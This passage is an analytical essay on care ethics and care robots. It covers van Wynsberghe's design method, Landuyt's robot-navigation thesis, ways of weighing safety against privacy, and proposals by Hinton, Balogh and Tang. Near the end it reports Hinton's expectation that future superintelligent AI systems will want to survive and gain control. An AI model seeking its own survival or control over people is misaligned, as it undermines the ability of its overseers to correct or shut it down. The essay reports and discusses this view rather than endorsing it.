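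Paro provides some evidence of such work. The researcher James Wright studied its use in a Japanese nursing home for people with dementia. The residents seemed happy with the robot seal, but the staff were more ambivalent. They had to supervise its use constantly and deal with residents who became anxious, jealous or too attached to it. Nobody recognised this as extra work or supported them in it.

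This case comes from only one nursing home, and van Wynsberghe's method might have caught the problem. A researcher who watched residents use Paro in the fourth step and compared everyone's responsibilities in the fifth should have noticed the extra supervision. The case is a good reason to describe carers' emotional work explicitly, but it doesn't show that a design method must overlook that work.

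The argument about the wee-bot is more serious for van Wynsberghe. An underpaid nurse on an understaffed ward can still be attentive, responsible, competent and responsive. Liedo and colleagues say that care values are not fully realised in such conditions. One could also say that the care is good but the arrangement is unjust. On either view, evaluating only these four elements would miss something important.

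Van Wynsberghe could reply that nobody should expect a design method to reform nurses' pay. Liedo and colleagues largely agree, since they consider the method valuable for design and want to make it part of a wider political proposal. They also give plausible reasons to think that robots make reform less likely, but no example of an employer that put off improving conditions after buying a robot. They report that heavy public investment in robots in Japan has gone along with new efforts to recruit care workers.

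They propose two changes to van Wynsberghe's approach. First, designers should ask whether a robot will add to carers' emotional labour or ease it. Employers who introduce the robot should ask what training carers need, and whether this training will disrupt the moments when others recognise the carers' work. Second, evaluators should ask who gets out of caring, and whether the robot makes that easier. This would add Tronto's fifth phase, caring with, which van Wynsberghe leaves out.

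Both parts could fit into van Wynsberghe's six steps. In the second step, the researcher would record what the work demands of the nurses as well as what it gives the patients. In the fifth, she could also describe how the practice would look if the money were spent on something other than a robot. For the urine samples, she would describe a ward with enough nurses that each could put on protective clothing. If that ward did nearly as well as the one with the wee-bot, the hospital would have to explain why it preferred the robot.

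## What care workers and engineers found when they applied care values

Austrian researchers knew of no earlier study that had followed van Wynsberghe's method, and they tried its first steps themselves in *From care practices to speculative vignettes*. They accompanied seven care workers for four to eight hours each and interviewed six of them. They then held three workshops in which a care worker and a care-home resident used cards to talk about good care. The seven care workers and three residents who took part in the interviews and workshops were all women. The researchers based the cards on van Wynsberghe's framework but didn't start from Tronto's four elements, because people's experience of care might not fit those categories.

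The participants talked a great deal about trust and the routines that build it. One home-care worker described taking over a client's washing a little at a time, beginning with her back, so the client would find it easier to accept more help later. Another client was ashamed of her wound and would let only one worker dress it. A resident said her fear went away when she saw carers she knew.

Care workers also described negotiating. They had a care plan to complete, but a woman with dementia might say she didn't want to eat, so they would try to coax her into taking a spoonful or two. Relatives and clients sometimes wanted different things. The workers thought they had to look after themselves too, for instance by leaving their worries about residents at work and refusing to let clients shout at them.

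Equipment and software also affected care. Home-care clients paid by the quarter-hour, so one worker ended a visit in the timekeeping app before finishing her notes and recorded the last two minutes as travel time. Care-home staff were grateful for their mechanical lift because they and the residents could get hurt without it. Van Wynsberghe had mainly noticed that such a lift takes away touch and eye contact.

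An engineer who checked a design only against Tronto's four elements could miss trust and carers' need to look after themselves, both of which mattered to these women. But the study doesn't show that trust is a basic value. In most of the women's examples, trust matters at least partly because it lets a carer wash someone or dress a wound without frightening them. The sample was small and came from one care organisation, and the themes reflect the workers' views more than the residents'.

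The researchers then wrote six short fictional scenes about robots in a care home. In one, a robot announces that a pain assessment is due in front of a resident who hates talking about her arthritis. Her carer skips the assessment and suggests hand exercises instead. In another, a robot works out the bedtime of a woman with advanced dementia by averaging her children's contradictory answers, which hides their disagreement. The scenes are well-informed guesses about what could go wrong and were not meant to test any robot.

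### When care homes tried real robots

*Ethical Design of Social Robots in Aged Care* (Yuan, Coghlan and colleagues, 2023) reviews 18 studies of humanoid robots in residential care, published between 2006 and 2022, and sorts their findings under Tronto's four elements.

The robots were poor at attentiveness. One resident told a robot he was worried that a nurse had given him the wrong dose of medicine, and its answer dismissed his worry. A song brought back memories that upset another resident, and the robot kept playing music that made her sad.

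Staff often took on more responsibility. A robot called Zora could hold a conversation only if a carer typed its words. An activity with Zora took two carers, one for the robot and one for the residents, but many homes had only one available. Some carers compared another robot to an extra patient with dementia who needed continuous care.

The results for competence were mixed. A robot that monitored residents at night made carers less tired. But when a robot joined a walking group for people with dementia, staff had to follow its fixed route and speed. They normally adjusted both to how the residents were that day. One man was pleased that a robot greeted him by name every day, and said nobody at the care centre responded to him as it did. A person was remotely controlling what that robot said, so the man was partly enjoying human attention.

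As for responsiveness, carers in one study designed games for the robot around what their residents liked. Staff and residents used these games more than the ones the researchers had designed.

Yuan and colleagues left out any finding that didn't fit one of the four elements, so we can't tell from their review whether the four are enough. It does show that a robot can do its task and still make care worse, as in the walking group. They recommend that designers consider carers' needs as well as residents', weigh a robot's costs against its benefits, plan how staff and robot will divide the work, and keep improving the robot after it arrives.

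### The same words in a robotics company

Nicolas Landuyt applied the method to engineering in *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, his master's thesis at Delft University of Technology (January 2026). He wrote it during an internship at Heemskerk Innovative Technology, a small Dutch company with roots in nuclear technology and remote-controlled machines. Landuyt worked on the navigation software for the PAL Tiago, a robot with a wheeled base. Its imagined job was to carry supplies or waste along corridors that patients, visitors and staff also use. It would not touch anyone, so the ethical questions were about how it should move around people.

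In the first phase, Landuyt drew on interviews with 19 engineers and caregivers. He found that the two groups used the same words for different things:

| Value | Care staff | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | Reading a patient's body and unspoken signals | Detecting people and obstacles with sensors |
| Responsibility | Relieving staff of work | Being accountable when the system fails |
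| Competence | Winning patients' trust | Completing the task |
| Responsiveness | Making the patient feel heard | Signalling that the robot has received a command |
| Reciprocity | An exchange that is part of care, such as talking over coffee | Nice to have, but secondary |
| Justice | Not excluding older people | A standard solution for everyone |

Some of these differences are smaller than they look. One engineer called attentiveness "a trigger", meaning that a sensor detects a patient leaving his bed and sends an alarm. A nurse would rightly say that attentiveness involves more than this, but the alarm could help her notice that an unsteady man has got up. So the engineer may have been describing what a robot can contribute to attentiveness rather than his whole idea of it. The disagreement about reciprocity seems more serious. If the conversation over coffee is part of the care, a robot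 that saves time by removing it makes the care worse, but an engineer who thinks the conversation is secondary will count the saved time as a gain.

Landuyt gathered evidence from the two groups differently, which weakens the comparison. He formally interviewed only four engineers, for 45 to 60 minutes each. For the care staff, he relied on watching interviews conducted by the project's partners and on asking nurses and therapists questions while the robot was in their care home. Some of the difference between the groups may come from the questions they were asked.

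The engineers did want to help patients. One explained that a patient's experience was hard to take into account during development because he couldn't measure it the way he could measure how many kilograms a robot lifts. The project leader said they left this kind of checking to "the last chance". The engineers also complained that van Wynsberghe's method goes from describing a robot to evaluating the practice with the robot in it, and gives little guidance on the work in between. Landuyt concluded that they had the will to do good but lacked "moral skill", by which he meant tools for turning values into designs. He added a development phase to the method.

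### Turning values into constraints

To get from values to software, Landuyt used a value hierarchy, a tool that he took from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel. The designer writes a value at the top, derives a norm from it, and then derives a technical requirement from the norm. He did this for three values:

1. Responsiveness: people should be able to tell from the robot's movement where it is going, so the software must choose paths that show its intention.
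2. Attentiveness: the robot should give people priority over objects, so the software must be able to apply different costs near people.
3. Justice: the robot should share the burden of making way fairly, so engineers must be able to adjust its behaviour for different institutions.

An engineer can work with these requirements, but the first one loses most of what Tronto meant by responsiveness. A robot that signals its turns to a patient gets no information back about whether he is frightened, so it could signal every turn perfectly and still frighten him every morning. The second requirement is closer to attentiveness, though software that tracks only people's positions and movements can't distinguish a strolling visitor from a patient who is about to faint.

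The requirements led Landuyt to a navigation method called Social Momentum, which the roboticist Christoforos Mavrogiannis and colleagues had developed. Every 0.05 seconds, the software generates 250 possible paths for the next three seconds and gives each a cost. In simplified form, the cost is:

cost = (goal weight × goal cost) + (safety weight × obstacle cost) + (social weight × momentum cost)

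The robot favours paths with low costs. The goal cost is lower for paths that progress towards the destination, and the obstacle cost discourages collisions. The momentum cost depends on the positions and velocities of the robot and a nearby person. The software uses these to calculate a number that is positive if they are passing on one side and negative if on the other. It rewards paths that keep the sign the same and penalises paths that change it. This is meant to prevent the robot and the person from repeatedly moving to the same side, as two people sometimes do in a corridor.

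Landuyt found that somebody had already set the weights in the code he inherited. Keeping to one side had a weight of −11, which lowers the cost, while progress towards the goal had a weight of 2. Nobody could change these numbers without editing the program. He concluded that they made politeness 5.5 times as important as efficiency.

That ratio doesn't follow, because the weights multiply different quantities. Someone who pays 11 euros a kilo for cheese and 2 euros a litre for milk may still spend more on milk. To know how much the robot will delay a delivery to keep to one side, we would need to know how large each quantity usually is, or watch what the robot does. But Landuyt is right that choosing the weights involves an ethical decision. With a different weight, the robot might cut across a patient's path more readily to save time, and the nurses on the ward would have no way of knowing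 that anyone had decided this. He suggests giving care staff a slider to adjust the balance between urgency and comfort.

Landuyt also limited how the robot could move. The Tiago can slide sideways without turning, which is efficient, but people find this movement hard to predict. He therefore made it turn to change direction and capped its speed at 0.4 metres per second, though neither change speeds up deliveries.

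### Which robot people chose

In the final phase, Landuyt compared Social Momentum with Nav2, a standard navigation system. He reports showing videos of both to 20 people, including carers, managers, engineers and care receivers. The videos showed a simulated robot in three situations: a busy hallway, a narrow passage with a wheelchair user coming the other way, and an emergency with a nurse rushing towards the robot. For each situation, participants said which system they would install permanently.

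He concluded that people judged the same behaviour differently depending on the institution. According to the thesis, hospital staff preferred Nav2 because it kept to its lane and was predictable, and found Social Momentum erratic. People in care homes preferred Social Momentum because they saw its swerving out of the way as attentive and Nav2's stopping and waiting as a lack of reciprocity.

The individual choices in the appendix do not support this conclusion. Landuyt lists only 16 people there, one of them a patient. Each cell below shows how many chose Nav2, then how many chose Social Momentum.

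| Institution | Busy hallway | Narrow passage | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care home for older people (7) | 4–3 | 6–1 | 1–6 |
| Hospital (6) | 5–1 | 5–1 | 1–5 |
| Clinic (2) | 2–0 | 2–0 | 0–2 |
| Disability care (1) | 1–0 | 1–0 | 0–1 |
| All (16) | 12–4 | 14–2 | 2–14 |

People from care homes preferred Nav2 in both everyday situations. Even if all four missing participants came from care homes and chose Social Momentum, Nav2 would still lead six to five among people from care homes in the narrow passage. The only sign of a difference between care homes and hospitals is in the busy hallway, where three of the seven people from care homes chose Social Momentum, compared with one of the six from hospitals. If the institution made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about one time in three.

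The hospital group also had no nurses. It consisted of two engineers, two clinical technicians, a manager and a doctor, whereas the care-home group included three nurses and two recreational therapists. Any difference between the groups could therefore be due to their jobs. The groups came from different workplaces, but everyone saw the robot in the same simulated corridor, modelled on a hospital.

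People's choices depended much more on the situation than on the institution. Twelve of the 16 people chose Nav2 for the narrow passage and Social Momentum for the emergency. They may have wanted a robot that doesn't get in people's way in both situations, and thought that this required staying predictable in the narrow passage and moving aside in the emergency.

People might also have disliked Social Momentum in the everyday scenes for technical reasons. It moved more smoothly than Nav2, and Landuyt had treated smoothness as a sign of attentiveness. But it often came within 45 centimetres of people, while Nav2 generally kept further away in the busy hallway. Landuyt acknowledges that Social Momentum was bad at taking account of walls, and that the simulated people never reacted to the robot. So participants may have been rejecting an unfinished system rather than the idea of a robot that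 gives way.

Landuyt nevertheless recommends separate settings, with the robot keeping to its path in hospitals and giving way in care homes. This may be sensible, since many care-home residents can't step aside quickly, but his preference data offer little support for it. The details are also unreliable. He recommends an average speed above 0.8 metres per second in hospitals, twice the limit he had set for Social Momentum. He says in one place that the robot should keep a wider margin in care homes than in hospitals, and in another the opposite.

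His evidence that the revised method helps engineers is more encouraging but informal. The engineers sat silently through a text presentation of ethical requirements, then began to argue about them once he drew the process as a cycle. He observed this as a member of the team, so it is hard to tell how much of the change was due to the diagram and how much to him.

### Caregivers in three countries

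A much larger study, *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (Londoño, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), compared survey responses from 298 people with professional experience or affiliation in healthcare, 152 in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile. Each participant watched videos of four robots, which delivered supplies, helped patients into bed, measured vital signs or helped patients walk. Participants then rated the robots on seven-point scales and could answer open questions about ethics.

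Both groups thought the robots were ethically acceptable, with average ratings between 5.8 and 6.5. Both rated the walking robot highest and the delivery robot second. The type of robot accounted for only 1.6 per cent of the variation in ethical ratings, and the difference between the groups for 1.1 per cent. The groups did not differ significantly in how they judged particular robots.

The groups differed more in whether they expected to use the robots. Expected use of the delivery robot averaged 4.9 in the United States and 3.7 in Mexico and Chile, although the Latin American group had rated it slightly higher ethically. Londoño and colleagues suggest that cost may explain this, since participants from Mexico and Chile often mentioned the price of robots and unequal access to them. If so, people can agree on what is good and still choose differently because their circumstances differ.

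In the written answers on fairness, participants in Mexico and Chile mostly worried about who could afford a robot, while those in the United States tended to worry about biased data and discrimination. The researchers put both worries into a category called "impartial evaluation", which they had drawn from ethical theory, so the participants may have had two different worries rather than two interpretations of one value.

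Participants also disagreed about how the same robot would affect patients' dignity. Some thought a machine could spare patients the embarrassment of depending on another person to move them. Others thought being moved by a machine would itself take away a patient's dignity. A patient might feel either way about being lifted into bed, so these answers may reflect differences between patients more than differences between countries. All the participants were responding to videos, and none had to work with the robots.

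### How to tell the explanations apart

If people in different places do judge the same robot differently, the claim about content may be right, and practices settle what a value such as attentiveness requires. Or the value may stay the same while people's needs differ. Landuyt gives an example that fits the second explanation better than he seems to realise. Hospital robots should be quiet so that patients can rest, but one roboticist told him that noise often doesn't matter in care homes because so many residents are hard of hearing. Landuyt treats this as a reversal of the value of quiet, but if quiet matters because noise disturbs people, the value is the same in both places and noise disturbs fewer people in care homes.

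A third possibility is that people agree about what is attentive but weigh it differently against speed. Asking people which robot they would install can't separate these explanations, because the answer depends on all three.

A better study would recruit nurses from both hospitals and care homes. About fifty from each would give researchers a good chance of detecting a gap as large as the one in Landuyt's busy hallway. Every nurse would watch the same robot in both kinds of corridor. The person walking towards it would be able to step aside easily in some videos but not in others, and the researchers would tell the nurses which. They would then ask separately what the robot's movement did to that person, whether it was attentive, and which robot the nurse would install.

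If attentiveness is the same value everywhere, nurses from both institutions should mostly agree about it once they agree on what the person needed and what happened to her. If practices determine what attentiveness means, some disagreement should remain even then. If the nurses agree about attentiveness but would install different robots, they are probably weighing it differently against other things.

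Researchers could also show nurses the same videos before they move from a hospital to a care home and six months after the move. A nurse might then say she hadn't realised how few residents can step aside, which would mean she had learned a fact. If she instead called the robot rude for passing someone who can easily step aside, though she used to think this polite, that would be better evidence that her new workplace had changed what she counts as attentive.

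Even if a disagreement lasted, one group might still be mistaken. On the ward where nurses wash everyone with the curtains open, staff and patients might all say that this is private enough. To find out whether they were right, researchers would have to keep the curtains closed during washing for a few weeks and then ask the patients whether they wanted them open again.

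## Whether a system can serve care by pursuing one objective

A nurse who has to choose between a patient's safety and his privacy can decide while she is caring for him, but engineers have to specify a machine's goal in advance, often by giving it a score to maximise. If care is one value, this seems fine in principle, because the system could estimate how much of that value each option would produce and choose the highest. If care contains several values, a single score has to combine them, and somebody has to decide how much each one counts.

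But one value and one score are less closely linked than this suggests. A monist may not want a machine to pursue well-being directly, because in practice it would pursue whatever measurement the engineers had used in place of well-being. A system that minimises falls might do so by discouraging the man from leaving his chair. A pluralist, meanwhile, can use a single score to record her overall judgments as long as she can rank every pair of options, just as a teacher can give an essay 65 without thinking that style and argument are the same thing.

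### Scoring two devices

Suppose the man at the washbasin has gone home, where he lives alone and sometimes falls. He could have cameras in his rooms, including the bathroom, with software that calls for help when he falls. Or he could wear an alarm on his wrist, which he sometimes forgets to put back on after washing. Suppose also that, on a scale from 0 to 10, the cameras score 9 for safety and 3 for privacy, while the alarm scores 6 for safety and 8 for privacy.

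Let w be the weight on safety, so that the weight on privacy is 1 − w. The totals are:

camera monitor = 9w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 6w

wearable alarm = 6w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 2w

The totals are equal when w, the weight on safety, is 0.625. The camera scores higher when w is above that, and the alarm when it is below. The alarm leads by 7 to 6 at 0.5, and the camera leads by 7.2 to 6.6 at 0.7, although nothing about the man or the devices has changed.

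Equal weights aren't neutral. If the designers mark privacy out of 5 instead of 10, the camera gets 1.5 and the alarm gets 4, and with equal weights the camera now wins by 5.25 to 5. As with Landuyt's robot, a weight means little until we know what it multiplies. Adding the scores is also a choice. If the designers multiplied the original scores, the alarm would win by 48 to 27, because multiplication penalises the camera heavily for its one low score.

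A monist could justify a weight by pointing to facts. If only the man's well-being matters, the right weight depends on how much falls harm him and how much he minds the cameras, so research could show that 0.7 was too high. A pluralist has no common quantity to measure, but she could ask the man what he would accept, such as how much longer he would risk lying on the floor to keep a camera out of his bathroom. His answers would give a weight that suits him, if he understood the risks and answered consistently. An average of other people's answers would be a worse guide, and it would be unreliable if bad care had lowered their expectations, as on the ward where patients no longer expected closed curtains.

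People don't always need to agree on an exact weight. If the man and his nurse agree that w should be at most 0.5, the alarm scores higher. If they agree only that it should be between 0.5 and 0.75, either device could score higher. Designers who picked 0.65 and announced that the camera had the higher score would hide that the decision was still open.

### Putting one value first

Ranking the values avoids having to weight them. The ethicists Heather Draper and Tom Sorell proposed a ranking for ACCOMPANY, a European project to develop a robot for older people living alone. They chose six values: autonomy, safety, enablement (helping people regain abilities), independence, privacy and social connectedness. They thought autonomy should override the others when these values conflicted.

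The project's researchers held 21 focus groups with 123 participants in France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom to find out whether older people and their carers agreed. The groups discussed four invented cases. In one, a 75-year-old called Louis falls about once a week and can usually get up with his robot's help. He once lay on the floor for several hours and developed a bladder infection. His daughters-in-law want the robot to alert them as soon as he falls, but Louis doesn't want them to rush round every time.

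Participants generally gave priority to autonomy, but in this case the predominant feeling in all the groups was that the robot should summon help after a fall even if Louis objected. The most common compromise was to give him time to get up first. One professional carer in the Netherlands suggested sounding the alarm if he stayed in the same spot for ten minutes. Participants mostly thought he could delay the call for help within narrow limits, but not prevent it. Draper and Sorell concluded that safety might matter more than they had supposed.

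The study is only weak evidence that these six values are the right ones, since the researchers wrote the cases to bring out conflicts between them. It is better evidence that people who favour autonomy don't want it to take priority every time. Participants often looked for a compromise, or assumed that the older person had agreed to certain rules before accepting the robot, instead of ranking the values.

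If we put autonomy first, we ask the man which of the two monitors he wants, but he still has to compare them. If we put safety first, we choose the camera, and we would do so even if a better alarm scored 8.9 for safety and 10 for privacy. Hardly anyone would give up seven points of privacy for a tenth of a point of safety. A strict ranking avoids weights only by ignoring how much of each value is at stake.

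### Setting minimum standards

The focus groups wanted something closer to a minimum standard for Louis. He could live as he liked, as long as nobody left him on the floor for too long. If we require at least 5 for both safety and privacy, the camera fails and the man gets the alarm. If we require at least 7 for safety, the alarm fails instead. Requiring 7 for both rules out both devices, so the designers would have to find something else, such as a sensor that detects falls without taking pictures. Requiring only 3 for both allows both devices and leaves the choice open.

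So minimum standards need justifying too, and a small change in them can reverse the result. But they are often easier to justify than weights, because designers can base them on a particular harm. For example, doctors can estimate how long a frail man can lie on a cold floor before he is likely to become ill, but it is much harder to say how many points of privacy an extra hour on the floor is worth. Minimum standards also suit the idea that care meets needs, since someone who has enough privacy may gain little from more.

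Designers sometimes look for such limits by surveying people. *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* (Kozlovski, 2022) describes a method in which designers try to reduce or remove "value dams", features that even a small group strongly opposes. If a few older people strongly objected to bathroom cameras, the designers might remove them from every bathroom, even though the man is most likely to slip on a wet bathroom floor. Kozlovski worries that surveys reveal only what people prefer, and Manders-Huits has a similar worry about value sensitive design.

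### Leaving the choice to the person

The man could choose for himself, as Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe recommend for patients who need lifting. He bears most of the risk, and it is his bathroom. His neighbour could also choose differently, whereas a company that set w at 0.7 for everyone would give them both cameras.

However, the cameras would also film the nurse who visits him, and his daughter may lie awake worrying that he will fall. In one focus group, a professional carer thought Louis should be told that he could stay at home only if he accepted the alerts. If the man accepts cameras because the alternative is a nursing home, he has made a choice, but other people have set his options. Draper and Sorell recommend an individual agreement before a robot arrives, possibly with a trial period. They also suggest that users might be able to pause the monitoring briefly, for example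 to have a private conversation.

Letting him decide doesn't tell him which device is better, and he might reasonably ask the nurse for advice. Letting people decide is also little help to those with dementia, such as Helen's father.

### When neither option is better

Suppose the man understands both devices and can't say that either is better. If they are equally good, he could toss a coin. Philosophers use the small-improvement argument to test whether two options are equally good. Suppose the manufacturer changes the alarm so that it no longer records where he goes for walks, and its privacy score rises from 8 to 8.1. The new alarm is better than the old one, so if the old one was exactly as good as the camera, the new one must be better than the camera. But the man may reasonably think that such a small improvement doesn't settle whether he should have cameras in his home. If he is right,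 the old alarm and the camera were not equally good.

A weighted total can't represent two options when neither is better and they aren't equal. When w is 0.625, the camera and the old alarm both score 6.75, and the new alarm scores higher than both at about 6.79. A more sophisticated formula wouldn't help, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Such pairs are a more serious obstacle to a single objective than the existence of several values, because a pluralist who can rank all the options can still give them scores.

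Ruth Chang calls this relation parity. The small-improvement argument doesn't establish parity by itself. The man may have overlooked a reason that would decide the matter, "better" may be too vague for the question to have an answer, or the two devices may not be comparable at all.

Chang's argument against the last possibility starts with an alarm so unreliable that the camera is clearly better. Suppose we improve the alarm in tiny steps until it is as good as the real one. It seems odd that one such step could make comparable devices incomparable, so the real alarm must be comparable with the camera too. Critics suspect that this is like arguing that a heap of sand remains a heap however many grains we remove, because one grain never makes the difference. Whether parity exists is therefore still disputed, and Kozlovski assumes that it does.

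Kozlovski uses the idea to criticise several design methods, including van Wynsberghe's. Her framework relies on four basic values that can't be reduced to one another and can conflict. The alarm may be the more attentive choice because the man hates being watched, but the camera detects falls more competently. Van Wynsberghe's six steps would describe this conflict without resolving it. Kozlovski is right about that, although van Wynsberghe didn't expect care ethics to produce verdicts by itself. Kozlovski less convincingly claims that the framework's pluralism rules out a ranking, since someone can believe that two values are irreducibly different and still put one of them first.

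Following Chang, Kozlovski suggests that people can resolve cases of parity by making a commitment, which, like a promise, creates a new reason. For example, the man might commit to being someone who accepts some danger in order to live unwatched, and this would give him a reason to choose the alarm. But a commitment can't justify an option that his other reasons already rule out, such as an alarm that never works. Kozlovski's rule of thumb is that the people a design affects should make the commitment. Depending on the technology, they might be individual users or a whole society.

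This is harder to apply to Helen's father. He may no longer be able to commit himself to anything, and it is unclear how a commitment of Helen's could give him a reason to accept cameras. A company that makes more money from cameras could also abuse this by declaring the two devices on a par and committing itself to safety, so someone with no financial stake should check that the ordinary reasons don't settle the choice. A system that advises Helen's father could show him both devices and the case for each, rather than just recommending the one with the higher total.

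### Maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for work on artificial neural networks, wants AI systems to care about people. "We need AI mothers rather than AI assistants," he told a conference in August 2025, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’*. He was talking about future systems far more intelligent than we are. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports that he expects such systems to want to survive and gain control, and doubts that people could keep them permanently subservient. The only example he could give of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother.

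Hinton treats care as a motive, much as Slote does. He doesn't need to say how many values care contains, because the conflict that worries him is between our interests and the machine's. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) quotes him as saying in November 2025 that we have to make such a system care about us more than it cares about itself. That would put us above the machine, but it wouldn't settle whether the man's safety comes before his privacy. A mother can put a camera over her baby's cot without asking the baby, but the man would expect to be asked.

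The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected at the same conference that this was "the wrong way to frame it". ABC 17 News reports that she wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Hinton could answer that good mothers also care about their children's dignity, but mothers normally give up control as their children grow, and in Hinton's comparison we remain the babies. And if mothering is work, as Ruddick thought, an instinct may not be enough, because a mother who loves her child still has to find out what the child needs.

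Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, has a different objection. Parents and children live at roughly the same speed, but an AI system may work thousands of times faster than people. A mother can hear her baby cry and stop what she is doing, whereas a machine might have acted many times before anyone could protest.

Balogh has tried to build a very simple caring machine, on the idea that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother. One neural network, the "mother", teaches another to care about people in a simulated world. The people get thirsty and ask for water, which is sometimes poisoned. The second network can serve them or earn a reward by carrying on with its own task. Balogh grades the effect on the person as 1 if there is no harm, 0.2 if a request goes unmet for too long, and 0 for poisoning. The network learns to grade its possible actions, taking into account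 whether it will still be able to help later. If it grades any actions at 0.5 or above, it may pursue its own reward only among those.

Balogh uses a threshold instead of multiplying rewards by grades, because a large enough reward can make up for a low grade. In a simplified example, helping someone has a reward of 3 and a grade of 1, while ignoring that person has a grade of 0.2. If the network multiplied rewards by grades, it would ignore the person whenever the reward for doing so was more than 15. With the threshold, no reward is large enough to make it ignore them. In the experiments, networks with the threshold did no avoidable harm in 486 episodes.

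This is a good argument for using minimum standards when a system has goals of its own. It can't show whether care is one value, because Balogh decided what counted as harm before training and measured all of it on one scale. Nobody in the simulated world wants privacy, for example. Hinton also believes that a caring system wouldn't want to switch off its care, even if it could, but Balogh has no general result on whether the network would choose to keep its protection.

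### Care in conversation

In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, Rousse (2026) writes that current AI systems mostly cater to people by satisfying their immediate requests and optimising for their existing preferences. Rousse thinks AI should instead support the skills involved in caring about anything. These include noticing new concerns, putting them into words, making commitments without being certain, and working with others through requests and promises.

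Suppose Helen asks a chatbot to write to her brother about sharing the care of their father. It could produce a polished letter immediately, and she would probably give it a high rating. If it first asked what was bothering her, she might realise that she minds her brother's silence more than the extra work. Rousse fears that when AI writes such messages for us, we lose the process that turns a vague concern into a real commitment. This is plausible, but Rousse offers no evidence of how often it happens. A draft might also help Helen start a conversation she has put off for months.

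Rousse makes a similar point about advice. A system that always recommends the "best" option may leave people less able to take meaningful risks. If Kozlovski is right that some choices call for commitment, such a system would weaken an ability people need for those choices.

Rousse also argues that people generate and realise values through their practices, so human values are not fixed objects for engineers to encode. This is close to the claim that care practices create care values, and it has a similar problem. Rousse accepts that caring in this sense is morally neutral, since drug cartels care about their operations too. Ethical care therefore has to respect further constraints, including accountability, autonomy, reciprocity and non-domination. If these constraints apply even to a cartel whose members don't care about them, they can't come from the cartel's own practices.

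*CounterMoral* (2026), a benchmark for testing whether researchers can edit the moral judgments of language models, uses care ethics much more narrowly. In one example, an edit changes a model's judgment of making a list of special dates from "thoughtfulness" to "redundancy". A care ethicist would first ask whose dates they were and what the list was for. Helen's list of her father's hospital appointments may be thoughtful, while an identical list from her brother may be redundant if he knows she has already made one. The edit can show that researchers have changed the model's label for an action, but not that the model has become better or worse at recognising care.

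### The 6-Pack of Care

Tang and Caroline Green, of the Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford, start from Tronto's account of care as a practice. They call their proposal the 6-Pack of Care, and they discuss the book they are writing about it in a podcast, *6-Pack of Care* (Tang and Green, 2025). The first five principles are attentiveness, responsibility, competence, responsiveness and solidarity, which the Institute's *Civic AI* page matches to Tronto's phases. They add a sixth, symbiosis, which means that an AI system should belong to a particular community, and that the community must be able to replace it or shut it down. Tang compares such a system to a kami, a spirit in Japanese tradition that looks after one river or grove and doesn't try to manage the forest.

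In a March talk, Tang (2026) described the six principles as a minimum standard. A system that fails any of them isn't ready to serve a democratic community, however well it does on the others. The project has published a main measure for each principle, such as the share of obligations an operator has kept. Each community decides what level is good enough, and the aim is to reach that level rather than maximize the score.

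Requiring all six principles suggests a pluralist view of what makes care good. But the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* also presents them as ways to achieve "relational health", meaning lasting, flourishing relationships among people and between people and AI. A monist could say that relational health is the one basic value and the six principles are means to it. A pluralist could answer that "relational health", like "well-being", is a general term for several goods. The proposal works equally well on either view.

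It wouldn't settle which of the two devices the man should use, however. A company could pass all six tests with either one. It would have to listen to the people it monitors, make someone responsible for answering alarms, and check that the device works. It would also have to put things right when he complained, let him move to another provider, and have a safe way of ending the service. These steps would improve the monitoring, but they wouldn't determine how much privacy he should give up for safety. Tang and Green would presumably answer that the people affected should work that out together.

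Tang's main example of people doing so comes from Taiwan, where fraudsters were using AI-generated videos of trusted public figures in advertisements. In 2024 the government sent text messages to 200,000 randomly selected people, and 447 of them, chosen by lottery to reflect the population, met in 44 online rooms. AI software transcribed the discussions and sorted the arguments. Eighty-five per cent endorsed the main proposals, and the rest said they could live with them. Tang reports that advertisements impersonating people fell by 94 per cent within a year, and credits this to giving citizens a voice. But Taiwan also changed the law, and the same rules might have worked as well if officials had written them alone. The better evidence for Tang's approach is that even the participants who did not endorse the proposals could accept them.

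At an Oxford conference on the proposal, the philosopher Anya Daly warned of "care washing", in which systems appear to care without being motivated by care. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI Conference* report says that Tronto urged people to think of AI as an institution and not just a tool. She also asked whether this kind of AI could resist the demands of "wealth-care". Tang answered by citing a discussion in which hundreds of AI agents, each representing a real person's views, had converged on publicly provided computing power, open-source software and the freedom for people to take their data elsewhere. This answer lists reforms but doesn't explain how anyone would get powerful companies to accept them.

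The project's reply to the concern about care washing is that AI doesn't have to feel care, but it does have to meet standards that communities can check and enforce. This is a good reply for the alarm, because the man needs someone to come when he falls. It is less satisfactory for a chatbot that he believes is fond of him. Like the child in Held's example, whose carer secretly wishes her dead, he would be mistaken about something that matters to him, even if the chatbot met every standard.

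A writer on AI safety known as plex raised a different objection in a published conversation with Tang. Plex argued that systems without limits will win because they will make more money and gain more influence than systems that stay small and local. Tang pointed out that manufacturers had stopped making Freon, a gas that damaged the ozone layer. Plex replied that they had reasonably good substitutes and that giving it up didn't cost them much. Tang answered that governments had agreed to phase it out before the substitutes were viable on a large scale, and that the deadline had forced companies to develop them. But plex doubted that anyone had ever held back a technology as economically important as AI, and the Freon example doesn't resolve that doubt. If plex is right, a company that met all six standards for the man's alarm could lose its customers to a cheaper competitor that met none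 of them, unless the law required both to comply.
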